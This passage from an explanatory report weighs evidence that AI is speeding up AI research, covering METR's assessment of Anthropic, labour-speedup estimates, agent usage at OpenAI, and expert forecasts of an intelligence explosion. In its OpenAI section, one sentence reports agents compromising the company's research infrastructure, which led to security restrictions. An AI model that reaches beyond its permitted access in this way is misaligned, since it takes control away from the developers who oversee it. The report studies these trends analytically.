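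When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice of benchmarks could matter too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guessed in May 2026 that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, so almost any return toward its earlier pace would have looked like a speedup.

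The cause is harder to establish than the speedup. In June, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might have used more training compute than the trend predicted, in which case the faster pace would fade. METR, which had the compute data, confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. This doesn't rule out growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments, and Tadepalli argued in November that growth in research compute explains much of the acceleration.

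METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speedup, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A new training method could also have contributed, as one did across the field when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. If AI causes 80% of a doubling of the pace of progress, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

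Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. It also includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

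The doubling is therefore a reasonable central estimate from people who saw far more than anyone else outside the company, and the 80% figure is an informed opinion.

### How Anthropic's own estimates changed

METR has reviewed several claims in Anthropic's regular risk reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, partly on the basis of a staff survey. In its May review, METR accepted the conclusion but said the survey was weak evidence because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI did all of it.

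In April, Anthropic described AI's speedup of its research as "well short of" a doubling. In August, it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests could no longer register further improvements.

The private version of the August report went further, giving a central estimate of the acceleration just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the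 company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic then said in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

Part of this delay is unavoidable. As METR noted in July, a measure based on capabilities always lags, because researchers can observe a gain only after it appears in a finished model. The rest was Anthropic's choice. For almost three months, people who relied on the public report had reason to think the speedup was further below 2 than Anthropic's central estimate.

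### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

A progress speedup of 2 implies a much larger labour speedup. Cotra estimates it in four steps, each of which needs its own assumption.

Cotra starts by crediting AI with the full doubling, and later widens the range because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next comes the split between hardware and software. AI did not make Anthropic's training compute grow any faster, so software alone has to account for the extra pace. If software normally contributes half of all progress, it must improve three times as fast to double the total. If it contributes two-thirds, two and a half times is enough:

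½ + ½ × 3 = 2

⅓ + ⅔ × 2.5 = 2

Cotra rounds this to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty in the first step. The figure depends on software's share of the total. On the low estimate of software progress by Gundlach and colleagues, software contributes only about a third and would have to improve about four times as fast.

In the third step, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1. The pace of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour when compute follows its usual trend. For software to improve two to three times as fast, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

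The table applies the second and third steps to METR's whole range. In each cell, the lower figure is the result if software contributes two-thirds of progress, and the higher figure is the result if it contributes half.

| Progress speedup caused by AI | How much faster software must improve | Labour speedup needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.8 | 2.2–2.6 times | 4.8–6.8 |
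| 2 | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 |
| 3 | 4–5 times | 16–25 |

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this and kept progress steady. A company that speeds up reaches the harder ideas with fewer staff and chips than it would normally have had by that point, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, while stressing that it could be much higher or lower.

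This step is a judgement, and it could have a much larger effect than Cotra allows. Suppose software has been improving twice as fast for six months, so it is six months ahead of schedule. Ho and Whitfill found that OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending 3.7-fold. At those rates, the product of the two grows 2.9-fold in six months, which raises the labour speedup needed from 4 to about 12. If software has been improving three times as fast over the same six months, it is a year ahead, and the labour speedup needed rises from 9 to about 77.

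Hardly anyone inside the company reports a speedup of 77, so at least one assumption behind that figure must be wrong. Software may be improving less than three times as fast, extra experiment compute may account for some of the improvement, or better software may reduce the compute each experiment needs. A labour speedup of 10 is plausible, but the method can't distinguish it from 5 or 20.

Cotra compares a labour speedup of 10 to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the rest of the world. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved that speedup by hiring more people, no matter how many.

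### Code, surveys and agent hours

The companies' own figures are a partial check on the estimate of 10, since most of them concern labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

The share of code written by AI is a weak measure of productivity. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, AI does 80% of it instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. The same work takes 60% as long, a labour speedup of about 1.7. Even if AI wrote all the code, the speedup would be only 2. AI also makes it easy to produce code of little value, which is why Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

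The amount of code is somewhat more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this implies. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, the standard formula gives:

labour speedup = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's figure hardly depends on how easily code can replace other research work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor replacement, AI must have made coding extremely fast for researchers to produce eight times as much of it, which leaves them a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers must be spending nearly all their time on it, so a smaller gain in coding speed explains the same output.

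The formula assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's trial with open-source developers, those allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's new code is longer to the same degree, the labour speedup falls to around 2. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it without AI.

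Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter is about 2.5. By the method in the table, that would make overall progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's statement in April that the speedup was well short of a doubling. Reaching 10 by October would require a large further increase. That isn't impossible, since code output per person had grown from 2.5 times the old level to 8 times in half a year, and Kwa's estimate excludes help with work other than coding.

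Staff give higher figures. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true effect was somewhat lower. By October, the average answer in informal polls on the company's chat system was about 12 times for the best internal model. This is close to Cotra's figure of 10 but adds little support for it. Employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR's earlier trial also found that developers can believe AI is helping when it is slowing them down.

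In an interview with METR, one Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI, they try far more ideas. If most of the extra ideas are worse than the ones people would have tried anyway, research output grows much less than the number of experiments.

### What OpenAI's data add

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the August figure at 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour day of human work. This figure doesn't measure how much the agents achieved, and several agents can spend hours on work that a person later discards.

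The agents are also getting expensive. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day in August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November, the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. The agents run on chips that OpenAI could otherwise use for experiments or customers, so adding AI labour already takes a substantial amount of compute away from those uses.

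In August, OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But its compute also grew a great deal in that time, and the company warns that the figures are hard to interpret. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the number of experiments or the amount of code, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

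People still provide much of the direction. In the first half of 2026, someone had to step in at least once during more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

On August 7, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra models after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In the following week, the chips allocated to training and experiments with these models fell by 59%, but researchers quickly moved other work onto the free chips, making up for about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one would expect if compute limits research more than ideas do.

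Anthropic describes a similar problem. Its employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. As AI wrote more code, people could not review it fast enough, and Claude now does some of the reviewing.

### Whether AI is learning to choose

If the remaining human work is mostly choosing what to do, the pace of further automation depends on how well AI can choose. Anthropic tested Claude models on this using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

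When the researcher had made a poor choice, the best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test shows that AI is improving at small decisions within a project, but that good human decisions are still hard for it to beat. The test provides little evidence about how well AI can decide which projects a company should pursue.

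Anthropic regularly tests new models on a well-defined task, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that real training runs would speed up far less, because their code leaves less room for improvement.

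METR came to a similar view of the whole research process. It understands that AI can't yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

### Why both sides can use these figures

A sceptic can point out that, on Cotra's estimate, AI progress is only twice as fast even though researchers work ten times as fast. Most of the extra labour goes into waiting for experiments and looking for ideas that have become harder to find, as we would expect from premise 4 of the sceptical argument. By the method in the table, going from twice the old pace to four times would take a labour speedup of 30 to 49, without allowing for ideas getting even harder to find.

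Someone who expects an explosion can reply that this happened with AI that still can't do the whole job. An AI as good as a human AI researcher would add far more than a tenfold labour speedup, and even a doubling is more than the word "modestly" in premise 4 suggests. If AI's help also compounds, the pace will keep rising as the models improve. Cotra's own naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

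The figures are some evidence against the most pessimistic assumptions about compute. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software progress. Overall progress could then be at most 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, which is less than the 1.8 times that METR's central estimates attribute to AI. A σ of 0.5 remains possible if the true speedup is near the bottom of METR's range, or if extra experiment compute caused part of the speedup.

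These observations can't settle what would happen with much more labour. Doubling the pace of overall progress takes a 6- to 9-fold labour speedup if σ is 1, and an 8- to 12-fold speedup if σ is 0.83. Nobody can measure the labour speedup at Anthropic accurately enough to tell which value of σ is right. But with a thousandfold labour speedup, overall progress would be 16 to 21 times as fast if σ is 1, and only 5.5 to 7 times as fast if σ is 0.83.

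*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence for continued acceleration at Anthropic, but a year of acceleration with growing staff and compute would not show that an intelligence explosion could happen on fixed hardware.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

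The technology writer Ramez Naam made a detailed sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published about six weeks before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

In a simplified model of a loop that sustains itself, each improvement leads to another at least as large. If the loop is five times too weak to sustain itself, each improvement leads to another only a fifth as large, and all the later improvements together add just 25% to the first one. If the loop is ten times too weak, they add 11%.

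METR's central estimates are hard to reconcile with such a small effect. If AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast, the later improvements add 80%, and in this simplified version the loop would have to be only about 2.3 times stronger to sustain itself. At the bottom of METR's range, a speedup of 1.3 with 80% of it due to AI, the loop would have to be about 5 times stronger, which agrees with Naam. These comparisons are rough because they use the average help that AI gives today, while a runaway loop depends on how much each further improvement would add. Naam's figure is no firmer, because it comes from an economic model of the feedback, and METR researchers who worked on one such model call its calibration very loose.

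Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's findings contradict this for Anthropic, unless the true figure is close to 1.1. But he makes that argument in a section about *runaway* acceleration, for which there is still little evidence. METR compared the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace afterwards. That comparison would give the same result whether the pace rose once and was otherwise steady or rose every month.

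METR's estimate barely weakens his point that real research is harder than benchmarks, because it covers well-specified tasks and METR said it might overstate progress on messier work. The estimate also doesn't affect the OpenAI data he cites as evidence of a weak feedback loop, since METR examined only Anthropic.

The most important argument that METR's findings leave open is Naam's, that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra relies on the same idea to get from a labour speedup of between 4 and 9 to one of 10. While Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, its spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, and it was hiring. Part of AI's contribution may have gone into preventing a slowdown, and nobody knows what the pace would have been if staff and compute had stayed the same. To find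 out, a company would have to stop adding people and chips for several months and see whether its models kept improving at the faster pace. None of the leading companies has much reason to do that while it is competing with the others.

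## What experts and forecasters expect

Until a company runs that experiment, forecasters have to combine existing evidence, such as benchmarks, growth models and reports from inside the companies. Their forecasts show which disagreements matter most, though they add no new facts about AI. If a forecast gives a number and a date, people can later check whether it was wrong.

### METR's pilot study

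In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and 10 *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. The survey took place before anyone had measured an acceleration at an AI company.

The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold speedup in progress. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much.

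METR then asked for the same probability, assuming that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Most of the earlier gap between the groups therefore came from the superforecasters' doubts that AI would get that good. Even then, both groups thought the pace was unlikely to triple by 2029.

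The experts put the probability of a tripled pace of progress above 50% only on the stronger assumption that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. That assumption is the study's closest match to an AI as good as a human AI researcher, and a tripled pace would still fall well short of fitting years of progress into months.

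The pilot had only eight experts, so these medians could move a lot if one or two of them changed their minds. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, and some participants seem to have understood the key terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the pilot's figures to illustrate how experts disagree, which suggests that there is little comparable work.

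METR later found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but this doesn't answer the pilot's question, partly because the baselines differ. The doubling is relative to March 2024 to October 2025, when the first reasoning models came out and capabilities across the field were already improving faster than before. Compared with 2018 to 2024, Anthropic's pace could be closer to triple than double. But for the pilot's question, the faster pace would have to last two years, and nobody has published the comparison in effective compute.

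### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys are older and ask about a later stage of AI, *high-level machine intelligence*, which means AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports what AI researchers thought in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares those views with answers from 2022 and 2023.

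One question asked how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct": once AI systems do "nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up the development of technology, including AI itself, and in under five years this feedback could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster".

In 2016, 12% of researchers thought the argument quite likely to be correct and 26% thought it quite unlikely, with the rest spread fairly evenly in between. The median answers to this and the related questions hardly changed over the next seven years:

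| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

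The most relevant answer is the 10% chance that AI becomes vastly better than people within two years of high-level machine intelligence. This favours the sceptic, especially since high-level machine intelligence is already far more capable than an AI that only matches a human AI researcher. The argument itself may have found more support because its time frame is five years and it is worded to mean only that progress "could" speed up.

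Between 2022 and 2023, surveyed researchers moved their forecasts for human-level AI 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the wording of the question. Their views on an intelligence explosion stayed the same, so they apparently didn't base those views much on how fast AI was improving. The survey therefore measures what researchers thought of a general argument and is weak evidence about today's systems.

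Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less research effort would have had one of the smallest effects. This supports premise 4 of the sceptical argument, although so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that some probably misunderstood the question.

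Wording alone can greatly change survey forecasts. When researchers named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, their combined answer was 17 years away. When they instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years.

### Company researchers and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven brought up compute as a possible limit, and five brought up data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with or judging ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the work on ideas to be harder to automate.

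Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers can see unreleased models and have seen earlier objections proved wrong, but neither group is neutral. Company researchers chose to work there, often because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers need investors. Academics have less to gain from bold forecasts, but one interviewee said that raising the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

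The interviews can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, seven of whom they found by searching for papers on subjects such as the intelligence explosion.

### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that the participants agreed AI companies were already using their best models to build better ones, and that most thought this would increase. The participants also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

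Experts and forecasters disagreed widely about how likely it was that an AI as good as a human AI researcher could quickly build superhuman AI. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, or slower progress that levels off while AI is still worse than people in some important areas.

Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to different views of how research works. AI might take over more and more of the work until the gains compound, or the gains might be too small to compound even when AI does most of it. A few tasks that AI can't do might delay all the others. The job might also keep growing, because each advance requires a new kind of work that only people can do at first.

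Both camps can explain away evidence against them. At the time, AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect fast progress see the feedback loop getting stronger, while those who expect slow progress see companies automating the easiest tasks first. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

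Mowshowitz says METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to expect faster progress. But both camps can accept that the pace has doubled and still disagree about what comes next. It would be more informative to learn whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do, which Toner and colleagues suggest tracking.

Workshop participants also disagreed about whether an AI that could automate AI research would be good at much else. Some thought it obviously would be, while others thought it would need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, to master each new field. If the latter are right, an intelligence explosion could produce an AI that is superhuman at AI research long before it is superhuman at practically everything.

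### How much of AI research is routine

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. Its *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the first *superhuman coder* will arrive. This is defined as an AI that carries out experiments 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, though it doesn't have to be able to choose which ones to run. Two of the forecasters expected it to have at least the research judgement of a typical researcher at a leading company, which would make it roughly as good as a human AI researcher. One of the forecast's methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI reaches the level of a superhuman coder.

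Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human help, and a 30% chance for 2027 (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). He argues that most AI research is hard but fairly ordinary engineering, in which researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. AI has become very good at many parts of this work. On a test of reproducing the results of published papers, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

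Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the Tülu 3 language models, expected a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration. His *State of play of AI progress*, an Interconnects article responding to AI 2027, describes research as messy and dependent on intuition about data. For example, the Tülu team found that a small dataset meant to teach a model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics, which they would not have thought to try from looking at scores. Lambert also argues that benchmark scores rise quickly because companies train for them, and that companies have too little compute to let AI researchers use it freely.

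Lambert's example is a better argument about compute than about judgement. A large automated workforce could find lucky combinations by trying many more datasets, but each attempt would need a training run.

Both essays also cited AI's lack of original discoveries. Lambert took it as a sign that better coding would not lead to important new ideas, and Clark gave it as the main reason not to expect full automation in 2027. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 weakens this argument in mathematics, though it doesn't show that AI can have equally important ideas about how to train models.

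Clark's forecast is about when AI will be able to do the whole job, with little about how quickly superhuman AI would follow. If full automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

### Forecasts that have met the facts

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reportedly expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply about 1.8. By Cotra's method, these figures correspond to labour speedups of roughly 1.5 to 2.6 and 4.8 to 6.8, respectively. Greenblatt's forecast was closer if he meant the whole industry, because METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The top of his range also matches the bottom of METR's.

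This miss shows that a careful, well-informed person can be too confident in a narrow range. It doesn't show that forecasters are generally too cautious, since people are more likely to talk about a surprising miss than a forecast that came true. People also still directed the research that year, so the miss is weak evidence of what would happen once AI did the whole job.

Other forecasters have also underestimated AI on tasks with checkable answers. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel about a test of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this score meant solving five of the 15 problems, so a few problems were enough to make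 the forecast look very wrong.

Cotra's January 2026 forecasts about software engineering were also too low. By May, according to Clark, Cotra thought it reasonable to expect AI to complete 100-hour tasks by the end of the year. At the recent pace, the best measured time horizon, about 40 hours in November, would reach only about 50 hours by the end of December. The May forecast was therefore probably too high, though METR's measurements are uncertain enough that it may not be far off.

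Greenblatt made a similar correction, but in the opposite direction from his speedup forecast. In 2026 he raised his probability that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, as he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a time horizon of years to decades on difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That prediction may prove too high, because METR's 40-hour figure is far lower, though it covers a wider range of tasks.

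Some forecasts about whole jobs also look too early. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt explained his doubts about this forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. According to METR, in November 2026 AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training.

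So far, AI 2027 has been more accurate than Lambert. Mowshowitz says the doubled pace at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario predicted, while Lambert had expected no obvious acceleration. But Lambert objected mainly to the scenario's later stages, in which AI progress speeds up from twice its normal pace to 100 times, and those predictions haven't been tested yet.

### Forecasts that share their sources

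Agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them work together. Greenblatt co-wrote the report on the Georgetown workshop and helped Cotra with the modelling behind the estimate of a tenfold labour speedup. Kokotajlo commented on a draft of the essay containing that estimate. Clark, Davidson and Eth all helped write the paper by Chan and colleagues. Clark works for a company that was preparing to go public, and even a sincere forecast that AI will soon do its own research could attract investors.

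They also rely on much of the same data. AI 2027 and Clark both use METR's time horizons, and several of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed named them as the measure to watch. AI does much worse on OpenAI's own research tasks, which suggests that METR's tasks might give a misleading picture of how soon AI will be able to do a researcher's whole job. If they do, many of these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.
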